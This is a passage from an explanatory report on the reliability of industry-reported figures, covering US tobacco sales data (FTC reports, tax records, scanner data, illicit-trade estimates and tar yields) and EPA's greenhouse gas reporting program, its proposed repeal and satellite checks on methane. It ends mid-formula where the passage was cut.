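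The FTC is slow to publish its figures. It released the 2021 cigarette figures at the end of January 2023, thirteen months after that year ended (Myers, 2023, *FTC Report Shows U.S. Cigarette Sales Fell to Under 200 Billion*). The 2022 figures followed in October 2023, and no later cigarette report seems to have appeared. The CDC updates its web page on tobacco marketing when the FTC releases new reports, and in August 2026 the page still gave 2022 as the latest year for cigarettes and 2021 for e-cigarettes.

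Manufacturers must answer the FTC's orders for data even if they would rather not disclose it, but the series could still end because the FTC can choose whether to publish its reports. Congress once required the reports, but a 1995 law left the decision to the agency. The FTC asked for public comments in 2001 and continued the reports after health advocates described how they used the figures. In 2024 it applied for permission to collect the data for three more years, arguing in its *Supporting Statement Cigarette and Smokeless Tobacco Data Collection* that no other source provides them.

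### Companies and products outside the orders

The FTC sends its orders only to the largest companies, not to the many smaller manufacturers and importers, and acknowledges that its reports are not meant to give a complete picture of the market. The set of reporting companies has also changed over the years, so coverage may not be consistent.

Confidentiality rules also bar the FTC from publishing a figure that would reveal one company's business, so it reports on a category only if at least two companies sell in it. In 2021 only one company sold heated cigarettes, which warm tobacco without burning it, and the FTC withheld the figure. Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking group, asked the FTC to order the maker of a new low-nicotine cigarette to submit data. The FTC declined, partly because it could not have published the data. Figures for a new type of product therefore stay unpublished for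 as long as only one company sells it, which may be when they would be most useful.

E-cigarettes fall outside the legal definition of a cigarette, so the FTC collects data on them separately. In October 2019, it ordered six companies to provide data, according to Counter Tobacco's *FTC E-Cigarette Report Shows Importance of Flavors, Price Discounts*. The resulting report, covering 2015 to 2018, came out in March 2022, and a report covering 2019 and 2020 followed that August.

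The number of companies has changed almost every time. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Trends in Tobacco Industry Marketing* gives six for 2015 to 2018, five for 2019, eight for 2020 and nine for 2021. Spending on e-cigarette marketing rose from $197.8 million in 2015 to $1.1 billion in 2019, then fell to $859.4 million in 2021. The fall is convincing because nine companies spent less in 2021 than five did in 2019. A rise would have been much harder to interpret, since the four extra companies could have caused it.

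The FTC added questions about nicotine pouches, which contain no tobacco, to its yearly orders to makers of smokeless tobacco such as snuff. It reported that those companies sold $1.06 billion of pouches, lozenges and similar products in 2022, up from $452.8 million in 2020. In 2024, it proposed also asking how these products are marketed. The FTC has published only one report on cigars, in 1999, covering 1996 and 1997.

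### Checking the companies' reports against tax records

Federal tax records cover small manufacturers as well as large ones. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), part of the US Treasury, compiles them from manufacturers' operational reports, which are due by the 20th of the following month. TTB publishes the figures in *Tobacco Statistics* about 45 days later, so January's figures come out in early April. These data also come from the industry, but a manufacturer that understates its volume to TTB pays less tax and risks prosecution for evasion, while its reports to the FTC don't affect its taxes.

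*20-Year Trends in Tobacco Sales and Self-Reported Tobacco Use* (Nkosi, Odani and Agaku, 2022) lists the number of packs taxed each year. Multiplying by 20 cigarettes per pack gives a total that can be compared with the sales that the largest companies reported to the FTC.

| Billion cigarettes | Reported to the FTC | Taxed | FTC figure as share of taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 413.9 | 422.5 | 98% |
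| 2005 | 351.6 | 363.0 | 97% |
| 2010 | 282.9 | 292.8 | 97% |
| 2015 | 244.2 | 259.7 | 94% |
| 2020 | 203.7 | 215.9 | 94% |
| Change, 2000–2020 | −51% | −49% | |

The FTC figures overstate the decline by about two percentage points over twenty years, most likely because smaller manufacturers gained market share. The comparison is inexact because the FTC also counts cigarettes sold to American troops abroad. Even so, the FTC series alone shows the correct trend.

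Year-to-year changes are less reliable. In 2014 sales fell by 0.2% in the FTC series and by 4.4% in the tax records. In 2015 they fell by 4.1% in the FTC series and rose by 2.1% in the tax records. Both sources count cigarettes before they reach smokers, so a large shipment around New Year can move sales from one year to another. Something similar probably happened in 1993, when the manufacturers' sales fell by 8.9%, then rose by 6.2% in 1994. The US Department of Agriculture, which estimated consumption until 2006, put the 1993 fall at 3% and found almost no change in 1994.

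The small rise in 2020 appears in both sources. Taxed volume went up 1.2%, so the FTC's increase did not come from a change in which companies reported. Neither source can show whether people smoked more that year or shops and smokers kept more cigarettes in stock during the pandemic.

Household surveys offer a check independent of the industry. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which Nkosi and colleagues also used, the share of adults who had smoked in the past 30 days fell from 27.4% in 2002 to 18.2% in 2019. That is a drop of about a third, while taxed cigarettes per adult fell by more than half. The two declines are consistent if the remaining smokers smoke less. Dividing taxed sales by the number of smokers gives about 18 cigarettes a day per smoker in 2002 and 13 in 2019. But smokers buying more untaxed cigarettes could also explain the gap, and these figures alone cannot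 rule that out.

### A tax change that turned cigarette tobacco into pipe tobacco

Tax records classify tobacco by legal category, and manufacturers can change a product's category. In April 2009, a federal tax increase made the rate on loose tobacco for rolling cigarettes much higher than the rate on pipe tobacco. Sales of rolling tobacco then fell steeply, and sales of pipe tobacco rose steeply. In the table, which uses Nkosi and colleagues' figures, 14.6 grams of loose tobacco equals one pack of cigarettes.

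| Million pack equivalents | 2008 | 2010 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | 630 | 184 | 113 | 54 |
| Pipe tobacco | 99 | 692 | 1,212 | 925 |
| Both | 729 | 876 | 1,325 | 978 |

The records for roll-your-own tobacco show a fall of 91% between 2008 and 2020, but those for roll-your-own and pipe tobacco combined show a rise of 34%. The combined figure is clearly closer to the truth, based on the survey. Throughout the period, fewer than 1% of adults said they smoked a pipe, while the share who rolled their own cigarettes rose slightly, from 2.6% in 2002 to 3.0% in 2019. People were evidently rolling cigarettes with tobacco labelled for pipes.

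*Fiscal and Policy Implications of Selling Pipe Tobacco for Roll-Your-Own Cigarettes* estimated how much rolling tobacco was sold as pipe tobacco. Before the tax rise, manufacturers paid tax on an average of 432,000 pounds of pipe tobacco a month. The researchers counted anything above that as rolling tobacco. This assumes that pipe smoking stayed the same, which fits the survey.

Cigar sales shifted in the same way. Between 2008 and 2010, yearly sales of little cigars, which look like cigarettes, fell by about 4.6 billion, while sales of large cigars rose by about 5.3 billion. *Tobacco Taxes* (2025), from the congressional audit office GAO, reports that some large cigars are taxed at a lower rate than little ones. Manufacturers' reports of what they sold under each label may have been accurate, but the trend in each category was still badly misleading. The remedy is to combine sales of products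 that smokers can easily substitute for each other.

E-cigarettes and nicotine pouches carry no federal tax, so federal tax records cannot show how far smokers have switched to them.

### Shop scanners and the market for vapes

Scanner data fill part of this gap and arrive quickly. Circana, a data vendor formerly called IRI, collects checkout records from convenience stores, supermarkets, petrol stations and other chains and uses them to estimate national totals. The CDC Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the CDC, buys a licence to the data and publishes summaries. In June 2026 it released figures up to March of that year, more than four years beyond the FTC's last e-cigarette data.

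Circana's participating retailers make about 90% of all sales of packaged consumer goods, according to *E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*. The share for vapes is much lower, because many people buy them online or in specialist shops that Circana does not track. In *How complete are tobacco sales data*, Liber, Faraji and colleagues (2024) measured how complete the scanner data are by comparing the tax due on the recorded sales in each state with the tax the state collected.

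In 23 states, IRI's data accounted for 92.3% of cigarette tax revenue from 2018 to 2020, and data from its competitor Nielsen accounted for 84.0%. Only four of the states, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio and Washington, had a suitable tax on e-cigarettes. In those four, the average share ranged from about 42% to 86% in IRI's data and from 44% to 89% in Nielsen's. Liber and colleagues summarise e-cigarette coverage as around half. An earlier comparison, *Sales of Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Cigarette Sales*, also found that IRI captured about half the volume estimated by another vendor, Euromonitor.

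Coverage of e-cigarettes in the four states stayed stable between January 2018 and October 2021, so the scanner data should have given roughly the right trend up to then. The market has changed a great deal since. *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* (Gromov, 2026) reports that disposable devices rose from 25.9% of the e-cigarettes in the scanner data in February 2020 to 57.7% in March 2026. If buyers of disposables favour vape shops and websites, coverage has fallen. It could also have risen, if convenience stores won customers by stocking the same devices. A comparison with state tax records would not fully settle whether coverage has changed, because vendors who sell illegal products may not pay the tax either.

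The trend in total sales depends heavily on whether the share of sales covered by the data changed. Monthly sales in the data rose by 18% between February 2020 and March 2026, from 15.5 to 18.3 million units. If coverage stayed at 50%, total sales also rose by 18%. If coverage fell to 40%, total sales rose by 48%, and if it grew to 60%, they did not rise.

Unit sales are also a poor measure, because one device may hold many times as much nicotine as another. Since February 2026, the CDC Foundation has also published dollar sales and the total milligrams of nicotine sold (Gromov, 2026, *CDC Foundation's Newest E-Cigarette Sales Data Briefs*). The nicotine total makes sales of different devices comparable, as the defined daily dose does for different antibiotics.

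Vendors also revise their figures. Circana valued the vape market it tracks at $6.8 billion in 2024, with flavoured disposables accounting for about 35%, according to a Reuters story in Pakistan Today, *Illegal U.S. vape sales worth at least $2.4 billion in 2024* (2025). Sales of these disposables had apparently fallen by 25% in a year. But an industry source told Reuters that the 2024 figures were preliminary and that Circana had revised its data on disposables upwards in the past. Comparing a preliminary figure for the latest year with a revised one for the year before will therefore tend to exaggerate any fall.

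### How much of the vape market is illegal

Companies need permission from the FDA to sell an e-cigarette in the United States, and by December 2025 only 39 products had it. Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026), in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, matched the FDA's list with Circana's data by brand, model, flavour, nicotine strength and volume. Unauthorised products made up 69.4% of the money that customers spent.

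A manufacturer can change the label of an authorised product without telling the public, so the researchers had to judge which close matches to accept. Those matches contributed 8.1 of the 30.6 percentage points. The researchers may still have missed authorised products with new names, which would make the illegal share too high. Leaving out vape shops and websites probably makes that share too low, since FDA inspectors have found unauthorised products there.

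A Goldman Sachs analyst put the illegal share at "roughly 70%" in September 2025, according to the CSP trade-press article *How FDA actions, tax hikes, illicit vape crackdowns reshaped back bar*. The agreement is weak confirmation because financial analysts also use scanner data and may have started from the same records.

Scanner data are now the only one of the three sources with recent figures on nicotine pouches. Monthly sales more than quadrupled between January 2023 and May 2026, according to *Nicotine Pouch Sales Data* (Gromov, 2026). Wider scanner coverage alone is very unlikely to explain this increase, because if sales had been flat, coverage would have had to rise more than fourfold, for instance from 20% to over 80%. The exact rate of growth is less certain.

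### Estimates of illicit cigarettes paid for by tobacco companies

Smuggled and counterfeit cigarettes do not appear in tax records, so their volume has to be estimated. Much of the best-known work has come from the industry. Philip Morris International paid the accountancy firm KPMG to estimate the illicit trade in the European Union for each year from 2006 to 2012, under the name Project Star. KPMG continued the work as Project SUN, whose sponsors included the other large international manufacturers.

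Tobacco companies lose customers to smugglers, which gives them a reason to measure the illegal trade accurately. But they also argue that higher taxes and plain packaging push smokers towards illegal cigarettes, and a high or rising estimate of the trade strengthens that argument.

KPMG's method starts with surveys of empty packs collected from streets and bins. Packs from other countries, or without the local tax markings, count as non-domestic. Travellers may legally bring some cigarettes home, so KPMG subtracts an estimate of these legal imports and treats most of what remains as illicit.

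The illicit share is calculated by subtracting legal imports from foreign packs, so it is sensitive to small errors. Suppose that 12% of the packs are foreign and that travellers legally brought in 5%, leaving an illicit share of 7%. If the travel survey misses some trips and puts legal imports at 3%, the estimated illicit share becomes 9%, nearly a third too high. The estimated trend can also be wrong if foreign travel grows and the survey misses the increase, or if collectors move to city centres and border towns, where foreign packs are more common. The manufacturers also commissioned the pack surveys, so KPMG's analysis relied on data its clients had supplied.

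A systematic review by Gallagher, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, *Tobacco industry data on illicit tobacco trade* (2019), examined published assessments of industry-funded figures. These assessments usually found that the industry's estimates were higher than independent ones, and often criticised how the companies had collected the data and how little of the method they had disclosed. The reviewers concluded that the industry's data on illicit trade were unreliable.

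Many of the assessments came from public-health researchers who oppose the industry, and independent studies sometimes define illicit trade differently or cover other years. The finding is also mainly about the level of illicit trade, and a constant bias would not change the trend. Outsiders would need the pack counts, sampling plan and travel estimates for every year to test whether the bias is constant.

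### Tar yields that fell while smokers' intake did not

Accurate reports can still give the wrong trend, as happened with tar measurements. Tar, the mixture of particles in cigarette smoke, contains many of the substances that cause cancer. From 1967 the FTC tested cigarettes on a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. In 1987 it closed its laboratory and left the testing to the industry, but it still collected the results through its compulsory orders. The average tar yield, weighted by sales, fell from about 22 milligrams per cigarette in the late 1960s to about 12 in the late 1990s.

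Manufacturers had achieved much of this fall by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke that the machine drew. Unlike the machine, people smoke until they have had enough nicotine, so they take larger or more frequent puffs from a diluted cigarette, and many cover the holes with their fingers or lips. Studies of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, found that people who smoked low-yield brands took in nearly as much nicotine as those who smoked stronger ones. When nicotine intake stays the same, tar intake is likely to stay about the same too. The US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in 2001 and found no convincing sign that the new designs had reduced the burden of disease.

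The reported yield (R) fell by about 45% while the amount that smokers inhaled (X) hardly changed, so the reporting ratio (k) nearly halved. An auditor who repeated every test would have got the same numbers, because the machine accurately measured the smoke it drew. Finding the problem required measurements of smokers themselves.

In November 2008 the FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance allowing companies to state tar and nicotine yields based on the machine test. It reasoned that the yields did not indicate how much smokers would inhale and could mislead them into thinking some brands were safer. The companies argued that they had relied on the regulator's own method. Altria told the Supreme Court that smokers could not sue over descriptions such as "light" under state law because the FTC had long approved of them. The court rejected this argument in December 2008. In 2006, in a case brought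 by the US government, a federal judge had found that the companies knew smokers compensate for lower yields and still marketed low-yield brands as less harmful.

The FTC kept collecting yields through 2016. From 2011, it required companies to report only results they already had, and it warns that comparisons between those years may be unreliable.

### The first reading of the 2025 youth survey

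Governments can also collect data themselves but leave the industry to interpret it. The National Youth Tobacco Survey asks American school pupils about smoking and vaping. Because it does not rely on sales figures, it also covers products from vape shops and websites. Glantz, a retired professor of medicine who has long campaigned for tobacco control, describes the release of the 2025 data in *FDA releases 2025 NYTS data without any analysis*.

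In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the CDC office that handled smoking and stopped collecting data for the survey. It later restored the survey and moved it to the FDA, which released the responses without analysis on March 4, 2026. In earlier years the CDC and FDA had published the results in a CDC journal before releasing the data.

Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, and a tobacco research centre at Rutgers University each published a summary the next day. The Rutgers centre added detailed tables three weeks later. Glantz reports that youth tobacco use continued to decline.

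Altria was not involved in collecting the answers, and anyone with the file could check its summary, as Rutgers could from the first day. This is a much weaker form of dependence than buying figures from a vendor. Still, readers who wanted results on March 5 could get them only from a company that sells nicotine products or a university centre, with no official account for comparison. An official analysis could also have explained whether the interruption in 2025 changed when pupils answered or which schools took part, and so whether the new figures are comparable with those for 2024.

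## Greenhouse gas emissions reported by the emitters

Like the biggest cigarette makers, large American emitters of greenhouse gases are legally required to report to the government. A cigarette company can count what it sells, but most plants have no instrument that measures the gas leaving the site, so they calculate their emissions from other records. These calculations are accurate for burned fuel but poor for leaks. The requirement has been in doubt since September 2025, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed ending most of the reporting.

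### Who reports and how

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has collected yearly reports since reporting year 2010. It applies mainly to facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, according to a rule in the *Federal Register* (2026). This unit converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a century. Suppliers of fossil fuels and industrial gases also report, as do sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and injection sites report in total, across 47 source categories that include power stations, glassworks and landfills. Reports are normally due on 31 March for the previous year, and EPA publishes the data seven or eight months later.

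A fuel supplier reports the carbon dioxide that its products will release when burned, and a power station that burns the fuel reports the same carbon dioxide again. Adding up every report would count much of the carbon dioxide twice, so analysts have to total the reports from suppliers and direct emitters separately.

The reporting threshold can distort the trend. If a plant's emissions rise from 24,000 to 26,000 tonnes and cross the threshold, the reported total rises by 26,000 tonnes, although true emissions rose by only 2,000. The rules reduce the opposite distortion by requiring a plant that falls below the threshold to keep reporting for several years.

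Some large chimneys, especially at coal-fired power stations, have instruments that continuously measure the concentration of carbon dioxide and the flow of gas. Operators of most other sources estimate emissions using an emission factor, a fixed number that converts an activity, such as burning a tonne of coal, into an amount emitted.

A representative of the owner signs each report and certifies under penalty of law that it is true and complete. No outside auditor has to check it first, whereas the EU carbon market requires an accredited verifier to do so. EPA's software checks for missing entries, implausible values and figures that are inconsistent with earlier years. When EPA flags a possible error, the company must either explain why the figure is right or correct it and resubmit the report. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal point but not a leak that nobody looked for, or an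 emission factor that is too low for every company, because the reports would all look consistent.

### A boiler and ten thousand valves

Suppose a factory has one large boiler that burns natural gas.

1. The gas meter shows that the boiler burned 500 million cubic feet in a year.
2. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,026 British thermal units (Btu) of energy, so the boiler used 513,000 million Btu.
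3. The standard emission factor is 53.06 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu, and 513,000 × 53.06 kg is about 27,220 tonnes.

Small amounts of methane and nitrous oxide add about 28 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The factory is over the threshold and has to report.

This estimate is probably within a few percent of the truth. The factory pays for its gas by the meter, so both buyer and seller want an accurate reading. Nearly all the carbon in the gas leaves the boiler as carbon dioxide, and the carbon content of pipeline gas varies little. Any error is likely to repeat from year to year, so the trend is even more reliable than the estimate for any single year.

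Suppose an oil and gas company has 10,000 valves at its wells in one western basin, which the program treats as a single facility. To estimate their leaks under the method that applied until the 2024 reports, the company could count the valves and multiply by an average leak rate, which was 0.121 cubic feet of gas an hour for a valve in the western United States.

1. 10,000 valves × 0.121 cubic feet × 8,760 hours gives 10.6 million cubic feet of gas a year.
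2. If 80% of the gas is methane, that is 8.5 million cubic feet of methane, which weighs about 163 tonnes.
3. Each tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company reports about 4,560 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

The factor for the eastern United States was 0.027, so the figure for the same valves there would have been about 1,020 tonnes, and neither calculation requires inspecting the valves.

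An average is a poor guide to any one site because most valves leak little or nothing and a few leak heavily. If 100 of the 10,000 valves caused all the leakage, each would have to leak about 12 cubic feet an hour to match the western average. A neighbouring company with 300 valves leaking at that rate would emit three times as much but report the same amount.

The method is even less useful for tracking the trend. If the company repairs half its leaks, its true emissions halve, but it still has 10,000 valves and reports the same figure. If it neglects maintenance and the leaks double, the figure does not change either. The reported series follows the number of valves and does not show changes in how much they leak.

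EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* lists a 2016 rule that added emission factors for leaking equipment, starting with reports for 2017. An operator that surveys its site can count only the leaking valves and multiply that number by a higher factor. Repairing leaks then lowers the reported emissions, but the calculation still assumes each leak is of typical size.

### How the reports feed the national inventory

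EPA has used the companies' reports to compile the national greenhouse gas inventory, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). The inventory estimates emissions from the whole economy, including cars, farms, homes and firms too small to report.

For carbon dioxide from fuel, the inventory relies mainly on national statistics on coal, oil and gas use. It relies more on plant reports for industrial gases, landfills, and methane from oil and gas, because those emissions can't be calculated from fuel use. The methods used in the plant reports are often weakest for these same sources.

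When EPA improves a method, it normally recalculates the inventory's earlier years so that the whole series is on the same basis. It can do this only if it has the data the new method requires for those years. For example, a company that did not look for large leaks in 2015 cannot now report how many it had.

The plant reports also give detail that a national total cannot. In *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data*, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that monitors federal environmental data, used these reports to assign responsibility for emissions.

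### The proposal to end the program

In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the 47 source categories after the 2024 reports. The remaining category, petroleum and natural gas, is covered by Subpart W of the regulation. EPA proposed to drop local gas distribution from this category permanently and to suspend reporting for the other nine segments, which include wells, processing plants and pipelines, until reporting year 2034. Under the proposal, no industry would report its emissions for 2025.

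EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) gives a legal reason. Congress used a spending law for 2008 to order the agency to create the first reporting rule, but EPA now argues that no statute requires it to collect the data, except from the oil and gas segments subject to a methane fee. Congress created that fee in 2022, to apply to emissions from 2024 onward, but in July 2025 postponed it to 2034. EPA proposed to suspend those segments' reports until the same year.

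According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, EPA also argued that the program was "not directly related to a potential regulation". EPA said that ending it would cut red tape without harming health or the environment. In a fact sheet the following February, EPA (2026) said the program had no material impact on its core work. Internal briefing papers from February 2024, before the change of administration, had called the program a vital tool for tracking emissions, developing regulations and supporting international trade.

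EPA estimated the savings at $303 million a year from 2025 to 2033, with $256 million (84%) going to oil and gas companies and $47 million to all other industries. The program included nearly 2,300 oil and gas facilities in 2023 and roughly 5,900 other reporters, so the average saving is about $111,000 a year for an oil and gas facility and $8,000 for any other reporter. Cost is a much stronger argument against oil and gas reporting than against reporting in the other 46 categories, yet EPA proposed to end reporting permanently in those categories and to suspend most oil and gas reporting only until 2034.

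EPA had received more than 50,000 comments by November 2025. The Attorneys General of 23 states (2025) wrote in support of the proposal. While EPA considered the comments, it kept postponing the deadline for companies to report their 2025 emissions.

| EPA's action | Deadline for 2025 reports |
|---|---|
| Existing rule | 31 March 2026 |
| Proposal, September 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Final rule, February 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
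| Interim final rule, October 2026 | 10 March 2027 |

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) had asked for a delay (NAM, *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*). In February, EPA expected to decide the program's future by July 2026. In October, EPA (2026) was still considering the proposed repeal and extended the reporting deadline again, partly so that companies could benefit from any changes it might make. No final rule on the repeal seems to have followed by early December 2026.

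The program is therefore still law, but no company has yet had to submit its 2025 data. If EPA keeps the March 2027 deadline and takes its usual seven or eight months to publish, the public will see the figures in October or November 2027, about a year late. Reports for 2026 are due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after those for 2025, unless EPA moves that date too.

### What the oil and gas industry asked for

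Many of the companies that would save the most money did not want the program to end. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtains government records, published documents in August 2026 showing how the oil and gas industry had lobbied EPA. The American Petroleum Institute, the American Gas Association, ExxonMobil, Shell and the US Chamber of Commerce filed public comments in favour of keeping the program. Oil and gas trade groups also met EPA officials repeatedly to seek changes to the methane rules. The American Petroleum Institute had at least four such meetings in 2025 and asked for a fifth.

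The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, had made both requests in a letter to EPA's transition team four days before President Trump took office. It asked EPA to maintain the agency's emissions records, which the association's members used "to demonstrate the incredible progress our industry has made" in reducing methane. Investors and customers regularly ask for this information. The association also asked EPA to let companies make more use of their own emission factors and of advanced measurement technology.

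The progress the association wanted to demonstrate comes partly from how leakage is calculated. Utilities estimate much of their leakage by multiplying the length of pipe of each material by a fixed leak rate, so replacing old iron pipe with plastic automatically lowers the reported figure. It very probably lowers actual leakage too, but the reports alone do not show by how much. EPA's proposal would permanently end reporting by these utilities.

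A company-specific emission factor based on careful measurements at the company's own sites should be more accurate than a national average. But if each company may choose between the two, those with high leak rates will tend to keep the average and those with low rates will use their own factor. Total reported emissions would then fall even if no company leaked less.

The American Petroleum Institute argued that the program's benefits outweighed its costs, especially if EPA adopted its changes to the methane rules. The benefits it cited were high-quality data, a public record of companies' progress, and support for tax credits for carbon capture, hydrogen and biofuels. Its president said that companies prefer even stringent regulation to a decade or more of uncertainty. Edward Maibach, a climate communication researcher, said that oil executives will always prefer weak rules they already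 meet to no rules. These explanations are compatible, because a company can value an official record and still want the method that lowers its reported emissions.

The industry was also divided. Continental Resources, a large oil producer, wanted EPA to abolish the program, and the Ohio Oil and Gas Association wanted it to become voluntary. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, whose members include many small producers, objected that thousands of them would have to pay for complex calculations just to confirm that they were below the threshold. Exempting them could leave a large gap in the data. Recent studies cited by the National Security Archive found that low-producing wells supply about 6% of American oil and gas but cause about half of the industry's methane emissions.

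### A methane rule that breaks the series

The companies objected mainly to a revision of Subpart W that EPA completed in 2024 and applied from 1 January 2025. The revision added sources that the program had not covered, including very large leaks, known as super-emitter events, and some equipment that controls gas pressure and flow. Under a related program, certified outsiders can report such leaks that they find with satellites or other instruments. The American Exploration and Production Council, which represents independent drillers, told EPA in May 2024 that this related program served "an important function". A year later, the council recommended removing the program from all requirements.

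In spring 2026, a consultant told a gas industry conference that the new requirements would raise reported methane emissions by about 16%. Another consultant had predicted in 2025 that some companies' figures would rise to between four and ten times their previous level. Both forecasts could be right, because a few companies could see very large increases while the total rises modestly. EQT, a major gas producer, has cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. Satellite and aircraft surveys suggest that the official inventory seriously understates methane, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth.

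Switching to a more accurate method can distort the reported trend, because the reporting ratio, k, jumps once and the reported amount, R, jumps with it. If a group of companies cuts its methane emissions by 3% every year and the new method gives results 16% higher than the old one, reported emissions will rise by about 12.5% in the year of the switch.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
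|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method throughout | 100 | 97.0 | 94.1 | 91.3 | 88.5 | −11.5% |
| New method throughout | 116 | 112.5 | 109.1 | 105.9 | 102.7 | −11.5% |
| Old method to 2024, new from 2025 | 100 | 97.0 | 94.1 | 105.9 | 102.7 | +2.7% |

Either method alone shows the true decline, but a series that joins them shows a small rise. If a company's figure quadruples with the change of method while its real emissions halve, its reported emissions still double. Such a company could understandably worry about how investors will read the new figures. An energy analyst raised this concern at a trade meeting in 2023, predicting a "major PR headache".

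The usual remedy is to calculate at least one year by both methods and multiply the older figures by the ratio between the results. In the table, anyone who had both results for 2025 could see that the new method adds 16% and could multiply the earlier years by 1.16. Each company would need its own ratio, because the new method changes some companies' figures far more than others'. Several years of overlap would be better than one, since a company might have a huge leak one year and none the next.

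Weakening the revision before companies submit their 2025 reports would reduce the jump in reported emissions but leave more of the methane uncounted. Keeping the revised method and publishing results by both methods for a few years would make the reported levels more accurate while still allowing comparison with earlier years.

The suspension would make an adjustment much harder. The last oil and gas reports would cover 2024, under the old method, and the next would cover 2034, under whatever method then applied. The difference between them would reflect both ten years of real change in emissions and the change of method. The methane fee, which is charged on reported emissions, is also due to start with emissions in 2034, so companies would have a new reason to report less in the first year of resumed reporting.

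EPA's other recent changes are easier to handle. Starting with the 2024 reports, it counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 25. This raises methane emissions in CO2-equivalent by 12% even if the amount of gas released stays the same. Analysts can remove this effect by applying one value to every year, as they can with the World Health Organization's revised antibiotic doses. In 2024, EPA also added new source categories, such as ceramics manufacturing, with reporting due to start for 2025. Comparisons with earlier years should exclude emissions from these categories.

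### Missing inventories and their replacements

EPA failed to release its annual inventory report in 2025 or 2026, according to *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026). Staff had finished the 2025 inventory, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request and posted the documents on its website. EDF says they include the full report and extensive underlying data.

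A request of this kind can obtain a report only if an agency has written it. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability developed its own national inventory, which Lyon described in April 2026.

A university can reconstruct much of the national total from other official figures. It can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from fuel using the Energy Information Administration's statistics, which rest largely on compulsory surveys of energy companies. Large power stations also report their carbon dioxide under separate air-pollution rules. But a university cannot order a chemical plant or a gas producer to disclose its emissions, so an inventory that follows EPA's methods still needs the facility reports for industrial gases, landfills, and oil and gas.

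Facility reports for 2024 were due in May 2025, so an inventory through 2024 can use them. A complete set for 2025 will not be available before March 2027. Until then, researchers can estimate 2025 emissions by multiplying new production figures by old emission rates. This assumes that emissions per unit of production have stayed the same, so the estimate will not reflect any improvement or deterioration in how companies operate.

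EPA staff worried in a 2025 briefing that inventories from outside groups would lack the transparency, peer review and documentation of the official one. Competing inventories could also use different methods, so researchers could not safely combine them into one series. Still, the official inventory has these advantages only if EPA publishes it.

The University of Texas at Austin is developing a voluntary replacement for the facility reports, called the "Open GHGRP". A voluntary program could preserve the existing methods and keep willing companies in the habit of reporting, but its total would depend on which companies joined. If companies with falling emissions were more likely to take part, the data would show a decline even if emissions across the industry were flat. Researchers could follow a fixed group of participants, but they would still have no data from the companies that stayed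 out.

Some states are keeping or extending their own reporting duties, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. Others depend on the federal data. An internal EPA briefing named Iowa among the states that use the federal reports to compile inventories their own laws require. The attorneys general of Iowa and Texas were among the 23 who supported the repeal. Texas emits more greenhouse gases than any other state, according to the federal reports, and has no reporting requirement of its own.

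## Checking emitters' reports by measuring the air

Gas from a plant mixes with air that anyone can sample, so outsiders can estimate how much the plant, or the region around it, released. National studies using this method estimate that methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry are about 60% above the official inventory. These emissions do seem to be falling, but more slowly than reported. For HFC-23, an industrial gas, the reported trend was in the wrong direction. Company and government reports implied that emissions had almost stopped, while air measurements showed them rising to a record.

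### From a reading to an emission estimate

For a single site or a small area, researchers can measure methane from an aircraft on the upwind and downwind sides. The extra methane downwind, multiplied by the wind speed and the cross-section of the plume, gives the emission rate. Any error in the wind speed carries over into the result. If the wind is 20% stronger than they assume, their estimate will be 17% too low.

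This method doesn't work for a whole country, which has too many sources and too much shifting wind. Researchers use an atmospheric inversion instead, a calculation that finds the emissions that best explain a large set of readings. *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends* (Estrada, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate emissions in the contiguous United States for each year from 2019 to 2024, with readings from the satellite instrument TROPOMI.

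1. TROPOMI measures how much sunlight methane absorbs, which gives the average concentration between the ground and the top of the atmosphere. Clouds block the view, but 7.6 to 10.4 million readings a year were usable.
2. The researchers estimate how much methane the wind carries in from outside the map, so that they do not count it as American.
3. A computer model of winds and chemistry calculates how much a tonne emitted in each part of the map would raise each reading.
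4. Starting from EPA's inventory, the inversion adjusts the emissions in about 2,600 areas until the modelled readings match the real ones as well as possible. It also penalises large departures from the inventory, because noisy readings could otherwise produce absurd results.
5. The researchers divide each area's total among cattle, landfills, gas wells and other sources in the proportions that the inventory gives.

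For a single region, step 4 means choosing the emission rate e that makes this sum as small as possible:

(e − e₀)² / s₀² + (m − w × e)² / s²

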